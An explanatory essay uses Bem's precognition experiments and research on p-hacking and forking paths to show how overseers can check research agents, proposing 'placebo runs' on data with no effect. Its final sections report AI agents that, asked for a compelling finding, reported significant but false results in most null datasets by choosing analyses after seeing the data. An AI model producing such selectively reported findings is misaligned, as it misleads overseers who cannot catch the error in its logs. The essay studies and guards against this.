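# What parapsychology's significant results teach about validating automated AI research

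## Bem's precognition experiments and the problem they exposed

Parapsychology is the study of alleged psychic abilities, which its researchers call psi. These include telepathy, clairvoyance and precognition (sensing events before they happen). In 2011 Daryl Bem, a prominent social psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments on precognition in one of psychology's leading journals, and eight of them passed the field's usual statistical test. Few of his colleagues concluded that people can sense the future, but many concluded that something was wrong with the test or with how psychologists used it. Because they used the same methods in their own work, they also began to doubt research well beyond psi.

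The same problem now arises with research agents, which are AI systems that plan, run, analyse and write up research with little human direction. An overseer, who may be a person or another system, has to decide whether to accept an agent's finding. The overseer is in much the same position as the reviewers of Bem's manuscript, because the procedure looks ordinary and the results pass the usual statistical tests, but the effect may not exist.

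### How a significance test works

Suppose a woman claims she can predict coin flips. A tester flips a coin 100 times, and she calls each flip in advance. The tester starts with the null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect being tested does not exist. Here it means that she has no special ability and each call has an even chance of being right.

She gets 60 right. Under the null hypothesis, the chance of 60 or more correct calls is about 0.028. This is the p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true and the tester fixed the analysis in advance. A result is statistically significant if its p-value falls below a chosen threshold, usually 0.05. At that threshold, her score of 60 is significant, as is 59 (p = 0.044), but 58 is not (p = 0.067).

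The tester calculated the 0.028 by assuming that she has no ability, so it cannot be the probability that she has none, though people often read it that way. The number also depends on which scores the tester meant to count. A p-value of 0.028 is "one-tailed", meaning that it covers only high scores. A tester who would have been just as impressed by 40 or fewer correct calls has to count both ends of the range. The p-value is then 0.057 and the result is no longer significant, although the woman made the same calls.

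A false positive is a significant result for an effect that does not exist. If 1,000 people with no ability take this test, about 44 will score 59 or better by chance, even if nobody cheats and the tester counts every score correctly.

The p-value also depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data. Calling 53% of 100 coin flips correctly gives a p-value of 0.31, which is unremarkable, but calling 53% of 10,000 flips correctly gives a p-value of about one in a billion. The effect size is the same in both cases, three percentage points above chance. When an experiment has many participants, psychologists often express effect size as *d*, the average difference from chance divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

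### Nine experiments in reverse

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) ran well-known psychology tasks backwards. In an ordinary experiment, researchers show people something and then measure their response. Bem measured the response first, and then a computer chose at random what to show.

People who practise some of the words on a list remember those words better. In his Experiment 8, Bem gave the memory test before the practice. One hundred students saw 48 common nouns and typed as many as they could recall. After the test, the computer picked 24 of the words for them to practise. By Bem's scoring, the students had recalled slightly more of the words they later practised than of the others (p = 0.029).

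Experiment 1 was closer to the coin test. One hundred Cornell undergraduates, 50 women and 50 men, each answered two questions about personality, looked at a photograph of the night sky for three minutes, and then completed 36 trials. On each trial, the student saw two curtains on a screen and had to click on the one with a picture behind it. The computer selected the picture and its position only after the click. Guessing should have given a hit rate of 50%.

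Some of the pictures were erotic, and the rest were neutral, negative, positive or romantic. Bem's main hypothesis concerned the erotic pictures, because he reasoned that an evolved ability to anticipate the future might serve reproduction. Students hit 53.1% of the time on the erotic trials, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.01 and a *d* of 0.25, and 49.8% of the time on all the others. Each student had either 12 or 18 erotic trials, so the effect was about half an extra correct guess per student.

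If the computer's sequence of lefts and rights had contained a pattern that matched people's guessing habits, the result would have been an artefact, meaning a real pattern in the data caused by a flaw in the experiment. To check for this, Bem ran three simulated versions of the experiment in which random number generators made the guesses, and the hit rates were 49.5%, 50.4% and 49.5%. This is good evidence against a faulty randomiser, but it has no bearing on false positives caused by luck or by the choice of which comparisons to run and report.

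The nine experiments had 1,050 participants between them, leaving aside some extra control sessions.

| Experiment | Participants | One-tailed p | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detecting erotic pictures | 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 2. Avoiding negative pictures | 150 | 0.009 | 0.20 |
| 3. Priming (a word shown after the response speeds it up) | 100 | 0.007 | 0.26 |
| 4. Priming, second version | 100 | 0.014 | 0.23 |
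| 5. Habituation (later exposure softens dislike of a negative picture) | 100 | 0.014 | 0.22 |
| 6. Habituation, negative pictures | 150 | 0.037 | 0.15 |
| 6. Habituation, erotic pictures | same 150 | 0.039 | 0.14 |
| 7. Boredom (later repetition makes a picture less attractive) | 200 | 0.096 | 0.09 |
| 8. Recall of words practised later | 100 | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| 9. Recall, with more practice | 50 | 0.002 | 0.42 |

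Only the boredom experiment failed to reach significance. The mean effect size (*d*) was 0.22. Bem also reported that people who scored high on a short scale of "stimulus seeking" (they bore easily and dislike seeing a film twice) did better than the rest. Their mean *d* was 0.43 in the experiments that used the scale.

### Why a leading journal accepted the paper

The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* rejects about 85% of submissions, according to the magazine article *Daryl Bem Proved ESP Is Real* (Engber, 2017). In *Journal's Paper on ESP Expected to Prompt Outrage* (Carey, 2011), the journal's editor, Charles Judd, said that all four reviewers of Bem's manuscript thought it met the journal's standards, even though "there was no mechanism by which we could understand the results".

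One of the four reviewers was Lee Ross, a Stanford psychologist and close friend of Bem's, whom Bem had suggested. Ross did not believe in psi or trust the data, but he thought the paper should be accepted because it met the field's normal standards. He told Engber that "the level of proof here was ordinary," which he meant as both praise and criticism. Bem's standing may also have helped. Carey points out that the reviewers were all social psychologists who would have known whose work they were reviewing, and that none was a leading statistician.

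The reviewers had mostly checked whether Bem followed the rules. He had, and in some respects he did more than the rules required. He used larger samples than many studies of the time, ran nine experiments where a few would have been enough, and provided ready-made materials for anyone who wanted to repeat the experiments.

The journal published a rebuttal alongside the paper. In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) made three criticisms of the statistics. First, Bem had presented partly exploratory work, in which the data help to shape the hypothesis, as if it were a straightforward test of a prediction. Second, he had paid too little attention to the difference between the probability of the data given a hypothesis and the probability of the hypothesis given the data, the same confusion as in the coin example. Third,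 his p-values overstated the evidence. To support the third criticism, they reanalysed ten of his key tests with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, so it can support the null hypothesis as well as count against it. One test gave what they classed as "substantial" evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and six gave little evidence either way.

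That reanalysis depends on assumptions about how large a psi effect would be if psi existed. Engelbart and Michalaki note in *Feeling the Future*, a teaching text on the dispute, that another Bayesian analysis of Bem's data was more favourable to him. The wider argument of Wagenmakers and colleagues does not depend on the exact figures. They wrote that Bem "played by the implicit rules that guide academic publishing", and that many other studies in experimental psychology share the flaws they found in his. If following those rules can produce significant results for precognition, then a significant result obtained under them is weak evidence for anything, including unsurprising claims that nobody thinks to challenge. They quoted the statistician Persi Diaconis, who had written twenty years earlier that parapsychology, if psi is not real, offers "a truly alarming massive case study of how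 statistics can mislead". LeBel and Peters (2011), in *Fearing the Future of Empirical Psychology*, also treated Bem's paper as a case study of psychology's usual research practice, and added that researchers did too little to check their measures and procedures.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Daryl Bem and Arthur Conan Doyle* (2017), called Bem's study "crap" and objected to early reports that had described it as state-of-the-art. But the papers he ranked alongside it, such as one on beauty and the sex ratio of children and another on slow walking after reading words about old age, were well-known publications too. Whether Bem's paper was a good or bad example of ordinary work, it passed review at a selective journal.

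### 2011 and the replication crisis

In the replication crisis, psychologists discovered that many of their field's published findings, some of them from textbooks, did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Engber proposes Bem's paper as the event that set off the crisis, if one has to choose a single event, though there are good reasons not to.

In 2005 the physician and statistician John Ioannidis had already argued that most published research findings are false, partly because researchers have so much freedom in how they design and analyse a study. Parapsychologists had faced similar doubts by 1983, when they held a conference on their own "repeatability problem". The reforms that followed included larger samples, more replication and more caution about significance tests. Mainstream psychology adopted most of these reforms only after 2011.

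Other events in the same year as Bem's paper also undermined confidence in psychology's findings. The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel was found to have fabricated data on a large scale, and journals eventually retracted more than 50 of his articles, as *Charles Stangor's Failed Attempt to Predict the Future* (2018) recounts. A classic result on social priming failed to replicate. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how easily accepted practices could yield significant evidence for nearly any hypothesis. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later dated their own loss of faith in many published findings to about 2010. They thought that Bem's paper, the Stapel affair and the work of other critics who were independently reaching similar conclusions had all helped their message gain acceptance. Bem similarly told Engber that he gets more credit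 for the upheaval than he deserves, since others had already laid the groundwork.

### Correct numbers, false finding

*False-Positive Psychology* contains the clearest example of the error. Simmons and colleagues had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and asked for their dates of birth. After a statistical adjustment for the age of each student's father, the Beatles group averaged 20.1 years old and the other group 21.5 (p = 0.040). A song cannot change when somebody was born, yet the students were real, the analysis was a legitimate one, and every figure in the write-up was true.

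This is a statistically valid but false finding. The reported calculation is correct and its p-value passes the threshold, but the claimed effect does not exist. "Valid" describes only the reported calculation, not how the researcher chose which calculation to report.

Whether Bem's results belong in the same class depends on whether psi exists, and most scientists do not accept that it does. The main reasons, given by Wagenmakers and colleagues, are that nobody has a plausible account of how a future event could affect a brain in the present, and that the ability does not show up where one would expect it. For example, casinos stay in business, even though a gambler who could foresee the colour at roulette 53.1% of the time, the hit rate in Bem's first experiment, would have a 48.6% chance of turning 100 euros into a million by betting 10 at a time. Bem acknowledged that most academic psychologists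 think psi unlikely, and cited a 1979 survey of American professors in which 34% of the psychologists called it impossible, compared with only 2% of the professors in other fields.

Parapsychologists dispute the majority view. In *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, Rabeyron (2020), who is sympathetic to psi research despite his title, describes two camps. Sceptics attribute the positive results to error, bias and questionable research practices, while proponents hold that the accumulated experiments have already proved psi beyond reasonable doubt. Proponents cite meta-analyses that pool many studies, while sceptics cite failed replications. Members of a more cautious group, whose statement appears in *Entertaining Without Endorsing* (2018), disagree about whether anyone has made the case for psi and ask only for an open and critical hearing of the evidence. If the proponents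 are right, Bem's significant results may be true positives, but the Beatles result would still be a false one produced by ordinary methods.

Research agents now do the kind of work in which such findings arise. An agent typically starts with a question or goal, writes and runs an experiment, reads the output, changes something and runs it again, then drafts a report. Much of this work is in machine learning, where whole experiments can run on a computer. The question might be whether a new training method makes a language model more honest, and the agent may have to choose the test questions, the scoring rule, the number of runs and the statistical comparison. Bem took about a decade to run nine experiments on a thousand students, but an agent can try hundreds of variants of one analysis in far less time. If it reports only a variant that worked, that is a little like testing the thousand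 coin-guessers from earlier and writing a report about one of the 44.

An overseer can catch an agent that makes up a number fairly directly. If the agent reports an accuracy of 91% that no run produced, the logs will not contain that figure and the code will not return it. The same check cannot catch a statistically valid but false finding, because the number is in the logs and rerunning the code on the same data gives the p-value that the agent reported. Any evidence of the error would be in analyses that the agent ran but did not report, or in data that nobody has collected yet.

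## List the choices that can turn noise into a significant result

An overseer usually sees one analysis, though the researcher could have run dozens. The p-value on that analysis is accurate only if the researcher would have run the same one whatever the data had looked like. So before judging a significant result, the overseer should list what else the researcher could have measured, left out or combined, and whether they could have stopped early.

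These choices can turn noise into a significant result in two ways. In p-hacking, a researcher tries several analyses or stopping points and reports the one that gives significance. With forking paths, the researcher may run only one analysis but would have chosen a different one had the data looked different. An overseer with a full log can find p-hacking because the log includes the unreported tests, but it may not reveal forking paths because the other analyses may never have been run.

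### How quickly false positives add up

Suppose an effect does not exist and a researcher runs *k* independent tests for it, each with a threshold of 0.05. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^*k*

This comes to 5% for one test, 23% for 5, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. With 14 or more tests, a false positive is more likely than not.

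Tests on the same data are rarely independent. If a researcher scores the same answers in two similar ways, a lucky sample tends to raise both scores, so the second test adds less risk of a false positive than an independent test would. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who measures two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, then tests each outcome and their average. These three tests produced a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14% for three independent tests. The 9.5% rate is still nearly double the 5% that the researcher would report.

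### The choices one by one

Measuring two outcomes was one of four choices that Simmons and colleagues simulated. They ran each scenario 15,000 times on random numbers, so every significant result was a false positive. The basic study had two groups of 20 people.

| Choice left open | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Two outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Ten more people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
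| Adjusting for gender, or testing whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Three conditions, with freedom to compare any two or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two choices together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Each choice looks minor, but a researcher who uses all four will find a nonexistent effect more often than not. A stricter threshold of 0.01 helps only partly, since the combined false-positive rate is still 21.5%.

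The gender row covers two choices. One is whether to adjust the analysis for another variable, called a covariate. Simmons and colleagues, for example, adjusted students' ages for their fathers' ages. Adjustment can be a good way to remove noise, but a researcher who sees the result both with and without it has two chances to find a significant result. The other choice is whether to look for an effect that differs between subgroups. If nothing shows up overall, an effect may appear among women, or among people who are easily bored, and each new way of dividing the sample adds tests.

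Researchers also decide which data to exclude. Simmons and colleagues looked at how about 30 articles in *Psychological Science* handled implausible reaction times. Some excluded responses faster than 100 milliseconds, while others excluded those faster than 300. The cut-off for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these rules is defensible, so a researcher can sincerely prefer whichever one gives the clearest result.

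Stopping data collection once a result is significant turns noise into a significant result more often than many researchers expect. The p-value rises and falls as data come in, so a researcher who keeps checking can stop when it is low. In one simulation, the researcher started with 10 people per group, tested again after adding each further person per group, and gave up at 50. The result was significant 22% of the time. When the researcher tested only after every 20 further people, it was still significant 12.7% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop by looking at interim results.

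A researcher can also decide, after seeing the results, whether to report two experiments separately or as one. *The psychology of parapsychology* (Yarkoni, 2011) describes a researcher who gets a significant result, fails to replicate it with 50 more people, and reports both experiments as one large study. If the first experiment has a one-tailed p-value of 0.01 and a second of equal size finds no effect at all, the combined p-value is still about 0.05. Pooling can also make two nonsignificant results significant, since two equal-sized experiments with one-tailed p-values of 0.08 give a combined p-value of 0.023. Pooling is sound if the researcher planned it, but not if the researcher would have kept the experiments separate had that looked better.

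The last choice is to form the hypothesis after seeing the results. A researcher who finds an effect only in women, and then writes that theory predicted it, hides the other comparisons from the reader. The reader assumes there was only one test and doesn't adjust the p-value for the others.

Simmons and colleagues used most of these choices to get a significant result that a Beatles song made students younger, then gave the full account later in the same article. They had tested 34 students but originally reported only 20, leaving out the 14 who had listened to a children's song, "Hot Potato". They checked for significance after about every 10 students and had not decided in advance when to stop. Besides date of birth and father's age, they had asked students for ten other items, including mother's age, political orientation and the square root of 100. Without the adjustment for father's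 age, the groups' average ages were closer together, at 20.3 and 21.2 years, and the p-value rose to 0.33.

Their remedy is to ask authors to disclose the stopping rule, every variable and condition, and the results with excluded data put back and with covariates taken out. An overseer can require the same of an agent. But they acknowledge that these rules do not reveal whole experiments that a researcher ran and never mentioned.

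### Why one honest analysis can still mislead

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, doubt that researchers regularly try test after test until one works. They came to regret the words "fishing" and "p-hacking", partly because researchers who ran only one test assume the criticism does not apply to them.

In their example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths test when its questions are about health care, and Republicans to do better when they are about the military. A pattern found only among men would fit the theory, because men may be more ideological. A pattern found only among women would fit too, because women may be more sensitive to context. So would a difference only on the health-care questions, since health care is the more heated political topic. Whichever pattern appears, the researcher runs one test, and it seems to follow directly from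 the theory.

Suppose an agent compares the honesty of two versions of a language model that are in fact equally honest, using equal numbers of questions on ten unrelated topics. The agent plots the difference for each topic and sees that the largest is on medical questions. This seems reasonable, because only the new version was trained on medical textbooks. The agent then runs a single test, on the medical questions, and gets p = 0.03.

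The log contains one test, and the agent has hidden nothing. But if the largest difference had been in law or history, the agent would have tested that topic instead. It therefore gets a significant result whenever any of the ten topics would have given one, which by the formula happens 40% of the time. The agent should have reported the chance that at least one topic would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower, which is about 26%.

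A fork can also arise without anyone looking at the outcome. *The garden of forking paths* (Rubin, 2017), a paper on Gelman and Loken's argument, gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a psychological scale because it lowers the scale's reliability score in that sample. With a different sample, the researcher might have kept the question.

Gelman and Loken argue that the tests a researcher would have run on different data matter, because a p-value already depends on results that could have occurred but did not. Criticising people for tests they would have run on data they never saw may seem unfair, and Gelman and Loken accept that it is paradoxical. Researchers who insist that they would have analysed any data the same way could have shown this by preregistering the analysis.

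They also compare two studies of women's menstrual cycles that appeared in the same journal in the same year. One team counted days 6 to 14 as the fertile period and compared them with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. The first team defended its choice as standard practice. The comparison shows that standard practice left both teams room to choose their days after looking at the data, though it does not prove that either did.

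### What the record of Bem's experiments contains

Bem's own paper reports some of the choices behind his precognition results. In Experiment 1, 40 sessions mixed erotic pictures with negative and neutral ones, while the other 60 mixed them with positive ones. In Experiment 2, he changed the order of the negative pictures after 100 sessions, ran 50 more, and combined all 150 because the two sets of results did not differ significantly. He also used one-tailed tests for his main hypotheses. *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, his later reply with the statisticians Utts and Johnson, includes two-tailed figures. Experiment 8 is not significant on the two-tailed test (p = 0.058), and Experiment 7 was already not significant on the one-tailed test.

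A finding from a subgroup can fail when it is tested on new people, as happened in Bem's Experiment 7. In his earlier habituation experiments, a picture flashed on the screen 4, 6, 8 or 10 times. With neutral pictures, results were at chance for the first three settings, but at 10 flashes people chose the picture they were about to see repeatedly less often than chance (p = 0.04, two-tailed). With four settings, the probability of at least one significant result when there is no effect is about 19%. Bem interpreted the result as boredom acting backward in time and designed Experiment 7 to test it on 200 new people, where it did not reach significance. He attributed the failure to his decision to show the pictures long enough for people to see them consciously. He also reported that the effect was significant among people who were easily bored.

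Bem wrote in his paper's section on unreported work that the experiments "required extensive pilot testing" and that researchers try and discard many procedures. He disclosed several personality measures that had failed to predict psi and one small experiment that had found nothing, but he gave no full count of the pilots. *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (Replicability Index, 2018) quotes him telling Engber in 2017 that if an experiment "just wasn't going anywhere" he would abandon it and restart it with changes. He reported some of these changes but not others, and he had not kept close track of what he had discarded. He added that he "was probably very sloppy at the beginning".

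Bem sent his data files to the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack in February 2015, and Schimmack later made them public. *Was Bem dishonest?* (2018) points out that in the file for Experiment 5, the number of trials per person changes after the first 50 participants, and that about four weeks separate those participants from the next 50.

Second, Schimmack split every experiment in the set into its first 50 participants and the next 50. Eight of the ten tests were significant among the first 50, but none of the nine available tests was significant among the next 50 (Experiment 9 had stopped at 50). A real, steady effect of about *d* = 0.2 would reach significance in roughly four out of ten groups of 50, early or late, so it would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The later participants did show a significant effect when Schimmack pooled them, though he argued that their results were too uniform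 to be free of selection.

### What critics infer, and how Bem replied

The psychologist James Alcock suspected that Bem had created Experiment 1 by merging two failed experiments and concentrating on the erotic pictures they had in common. The change of pictures is documented, but the two failures are Alcock's guess. Alcock (2011), *Back from the Future*, also objected that Bem had run many tests without correcting for their number. The article was already circulating when Broderick (2010), *Alcock on Bem in Skeptical Inquirer*, reposted Bem's reply. Bem wrote that he had run one main test for each hypothesis, and that the rest were checks that a different method gave the same answer. This is a fair reply for several experiments. In Experiment 3, for example, he reported the result under two cut-offs for slow responses and two ways of transforming the response times, and all four versions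 were significant.

It is a weaker reply to the argument about forking paths. Gelman and Loken list other results from Experiment 1 that Bem could have presented as evidence of psi: success on all the pictures, success only on the non-erotic ones (because the erotic ones were distracting), improvement over the session (learning) or decline (fatigue). In a reply that Gelman and Loken quote, Bem and his two co-authors said that earlier studies had already pointed to erotic pictures and that the hypothesis did not come from exploring the data. Gelman and Loken say they have no reason to doubt this, but they argue that a theory about erotic pictures still allows several statistical predictions. For instance, if students had done significantly worse than chance on those pictures, Bem could have said that arousal had interfered with their precognition.

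Bem also stressed that four of the nine experiments replicated others in the set. He ran them partly to make sure that "forgotten pilot testing" had not misled him. This was sensible, but the replications were not exact. Experiment 4 changed how the computer chose its words, Experiment 6 added erotic pictures, and Experiment 9 added a practice exercise and used half as many people. Simmons and colleagues warn that modified replications give limited protection, because the researcher can make new choices each time.

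Other critics looked for signs of selection in the published numbers. Alcock found a correlation of −0.91 between sample size and effect size, as expected if Bem had stopped each experiment once it reached significance. Bem replied that nine experiments are too few for a stable correlation and that Experiments 7 and 9 probably accounted for it. The correlation is still negative without those two, but the other seven used only two sample sizes, so it is weak evidence either way.

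In 2012, Gregory Francis and Schimmack separately concluded that Bem had reported too many successes for the statistical power of his experiments, meaning their chance of detecting an effect if it exists. Bem had planned for 80% power, which would produce nine or more successes in ten tests about 38% of the time, so his results look suspicious only if the true power was lower. Even then, an excess of successes would suggest that something is missing from the report but wouldn't show what it is.

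Schimmack tried to work out how Bem got nine significant results in ten experiments. He calculated that luck alone would produce that many about once in 54 billion attempts. Exclusions could not explain the results, because Bem had dropped only 4 of 1,075 people. Stopping an experiment as soon as its result became significant, somewhere between 50 and 200 participants, would have worked only 30% of the time. Running every experiment to completion and hiding the failures would have required about 180 experiments and 18,000 participants, which would have cost $90,000 at the $5 Bem paid each person.

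Schimmack therefore proposed that Bem had started many small pilots, dropped the unpromising ones and continued the others, counting the lucky first participants in the final total. This fits both the fading effects and Bem's account of abandoning and restarting experiments. Schimmack estimated that the method would need about 3,900 participants. A reader commenting on his post put the figure above 18,000, arguing that most lucky pilots lose their significance once 90 ordinary participants are added. If the reader is right, abandoned pilots alone cannot explain the results. Combining them with flexible analysis would presumably take fewer participants, but the data files cover only the nine published experiments, so nobody can check how many others there were.

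### The same choices in machine learning

A research agent faces the same kinds of choice. Suppose it has five metrics, four prompts, three checkpoints and two ways of filtering the data. That makes 120 possible analyses of one comparison. The chance of at least one false positive can be far above 5%, although the formula for independent tests would overstate it because many of the analyses share data. If the agent keeps complete logs, an overseer can count the analyses it ran. To find the choices that depended on the results, the overseer also has to ask what the agent would have done if the results had been different.

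| Choice | Machine-learning form | How noise can become a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Several outcomes | Metrics (ways of scoring a model) | The agent scores accuracy, calibration and a judge model's rating, then reports the one that improved |
| Subgroups | Benchmarks (standard test sets) and their categories | It runs eight benchmarks and builds its claim on the two that show a gain |
| Conditions to compare | Baselines (the systems that a new method has to beat) | It drops a strong baseline, or tunes the new method more carefully than the old one |
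| Exclusions | Data filters | It removes refusals, unreadable answers or "ambiguous" questions after seeing how this changes the scores |
| Covariates | Score adjustments, such as for answer length or question difficulty | It keeps the adjustment only if the difference becomes significant |
| Stopping when significance appears | Checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) | It stops training, or picks a checkpoint, when the new method happens to be ahead |
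| Merging or splitting experiments | Seeds (numbers that set the random elements of a run) | It adds seeds until the pooled result is significant, or treats the bad ones as failed runs |
| Abandoned pilots | Prompts (the instructions given to a model) | It tries many wordings, keeps the one that works and regards the others as debugging |
| Hypothesis formed afterwards | The research question in the final report | It sets out to improve honesty in general and reports a method for honesty on medical questions |

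## Run the agent where there is nothing to find

A list of open choices shows how an agent could have turned noise into a finding, but not how often it does so. An overseer can measure that by giving the agent material that contains no effect and counting how often it reports one. The idea came from an argument about parapsychology.

### Parapsychology as a control group

In a drug trial, some patients who take a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, recover anyway, so the drug counts as effective only if the patients taking it do better. Crossman (2009), in *Parapsychology*, suggested that science needs a similar control group. Its members would run experiments, use statistics and publish in journals as scientists do, but the subject they studied would not exist. The null hypothesis would be true in all their studies, so their results would show how many positive findings selective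 publication, experimental error, misused statistics and fraud can produce without a real effect.

Crossman argued that parapsychologists already form this group. They use methods similar to those of other scientists, there is no particular reason to think they falsify data more often, and they get positive results. He took much of the argument from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had concluded that standard statistical methods are weak enough to sustain a field "in the complete absence of any subject matter".

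*The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (Alexander, 2014) compares parapsychology to the placebo group in a drug trial. To set up a "placebo science" on purpose, somebody would have to convince researchers worldwide that a nonexistent phenomenon was real, then fund them for decades without their finding out. Parapsychology is a natural experiment of this kind. By Alexander's standard, researchers in any other field have found something only if their studies succeed more often than parapsychology's do.

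Neither Crossman's essay nor Alexander's gives the rate of positive results in parapsychology, which this standard requires. Alexander says only that parapsychologists produce evidence about as easily as other scientists. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many experiments they ran, including those they abandoned, and Bem could not supply that number even for his own work.

### Objections to the argument

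The argument assumes that psi does not exist. If it does, some of the positive results are correct and parapsychology is not a placebo group. Accepting the argument therefore means deciding in advance that parapsychologists' results cannot count as evidence for psi. That would be circular in a debate about psi, but it is less of a problem in a debate about scientific methods, as long as the reasons for rejecting psi come from elsewhere, such as the lack of a mechanism or the profits of casinos.

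Crossman acknowledged another criticism, that some phenomena once classed with parapsychology turned out to be real and to have ordinary physical causes. He gave no examples, but hypnosis is one, since the Society for Psychical Research had a committee studying it alongside telepathy in the 1880s. Crossman thought telepathy and precognition were unlikely to turn out the same way. A commenter on his essay was more cautious, noting that many people had rejected Newton's theory of gravity because it let the planets act on one another at a distance.

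Parapsychologists may also differ from other researchers. Another reader wrote that part of a parapsychologist's job is to collect evidence that psi is real, whereas biologists do not need to prove that life exists. People who believe in psi are also more likely to study it. Both differences would raise parapsychology's rate of positive results above that of a typical field. But decades of criticism have made some parapsychologists unusually careful, which would lower the rate. Alexander was embarrassed to find that his own field seemed less rigorous than parapsychology. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more.

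Parapsychologists answer that they follow the rules and that critics hold them to a higher standard than anyone else, which they have also tried to meet. Alexander describes a 2014 meta-analysis in which Bem and three colleagues pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported a p-value of about one in eight billion. The average effect was small, but Bem pointed out that doctors accept aspirin's effect on heart attacks, which is even smaller. Alexander agreed that chance could not explain the numbers, but he did not come to believe in psi. He thought the experiments had picked up either psi or "poor experimental technique".

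An overseer can judge an agent without settling any of this. They can create material in which the effect is certainly absent, give it to the same agent that produced the finding, and count every run, including those that found nothing.

### How to set up a placebo run

A placebo run applies the whole research process to material that contains no effect. Bem's simulations with random guesses left out the researcher, who chooses what to measure and what to report. A placebo run has to include those choices because they are what it tests.

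There are three main ways to build one.

To make a dataset with **permuted labels**, the overseer takes a real dataset and shuffles the column that records who received the treatment. The missing answers, odd distributions and correlations between outcomes stay as they were, so the data still look real. Any difference between the two groups now comes from the shuffle. If the original experimenters assigned the treatment separately at each site, the overseer should shuffle separately within each site. To compare two AI models on the same questions, the overseer can flip a coin for each question and swap the two models' answers if it lands heads.

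To simulate a zero effect, the overseer writes a program that generates a dataset and leaves the treatment out of every equation that produces an outcome. The overseer has full control over the data and can generate as many datasets as needed, but the data may look artificial.

**An invented treatment.** The overseer adds a random column to real data and documents it as a record of who went through a programme, though nobody ran one. In machine learning, the overseer could train two groups of models that differ only in their random seeds and tell the agent that one group used a new method. The agent can then pick metrics, benchmarks and checkpoints as it would in a real project.

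Everything else should match the real task, including the instructions, the tools, the time limit and the rule for accepting a finding. Small mismatches can change what an agent does. In early trials described in *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), agents noticed that a dataset was smaller than documented and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the discrepancy. Each run also needs a fresh shuffle or simulation, since 100 agents working on one shuffled dataset would all encounter the same chance patterns.

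The number of runs needed depends on the question. If 54 of 100 placebo runs give a significant result, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of such exercises) is about 44% to 64%. That range is wide, but all of it is far above the 5% that a sound process should give. Even 20 runs can expose a serious problem. If the true rate were 5%, four or more significant results in 20 runs would happen less than 2% of the time.

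It takes far more runs to show that an agent is reliable. To measure a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points either way, the overseer needs

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456

or about 460 runs. With fewer, the overseer can still set a limit. For example, if 60 runs produce no significant results at all, the true rate is probably below 5%.

An agent that never reported anything would pass every placebo run, so the overseer should also plant a real effect in some datasets and check that the agent finds it.

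### What agents found in data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues, who are economists, wanted to test a way of correcting an agent's p-value by rerunning the agent on parts of its data. They needed data in which any significant result would be false, so they simulated 100 trials of an imaginary programme that helps people find work.

Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, with half of those at each site in the programme. The simulation gave each person an age, a sex, an education level, a work history and two hidden traits, and used these to generate nine outcomes, including employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress. It generated each outcome for 6 and 12 months after the programme. None of the equations included programme membership.

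The agents received the data and a document describing the variables and the general statistical method. They could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants to include and the covariates. According to their instructions, the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The agents were to explore the data as they saw fit, explain their choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. This is fairly mild pressure, and many human researchers work under more.

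The table shows how often each model's main finding was significant. The last column uses the formula from the previous section to give the number of independent tests that would produce a false positive equally often.

| Model | Significant main findings | Rate | 95% interval | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 98% | 93% to 99% | 76 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 88% | 80% to 93% | 41 |
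| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 74% | 65% to 82% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 54% | 44% to 63% | 15 |

For comparison, in Simmons and colleagues' simulation, a researcher who used all four choices got a false positive 60.7% of the time. An agent that tested each of the 18 outcomes once would get a significant result in at most about 60% of datasets, so three of the four models must have tried more analyses, for example on subgroups.

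The amount of searching does not explain the differences between the models. In reports with significant findings, the number of tests reported was typically 378 for Opus and only 90 for Luna. Hundreds of tests almost always produce at least one p-value below 0.05, so Opus's tests had probably produced significant results in many of the datasets where its report led with something else.

The tests themselves worked properly. In a related experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues ran analysis programs that Luna had written for similar data, unchanged, on thousands of new datasets with no effects. The results were significant between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, as they should be for a test fixed in advance. The excess false positives came from choosing the test after looking at the data.

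Artificial data do not seem to be the cause either. Gunsilius and colleagues also gave Luna data from three published studies of a workplace wellness programme, financial information for mothers, and ethical shopping. They shuffled the treatment assignments in the first two and invented a treatment for the third. Luna's main finding was significant in 99 of 102 runs.

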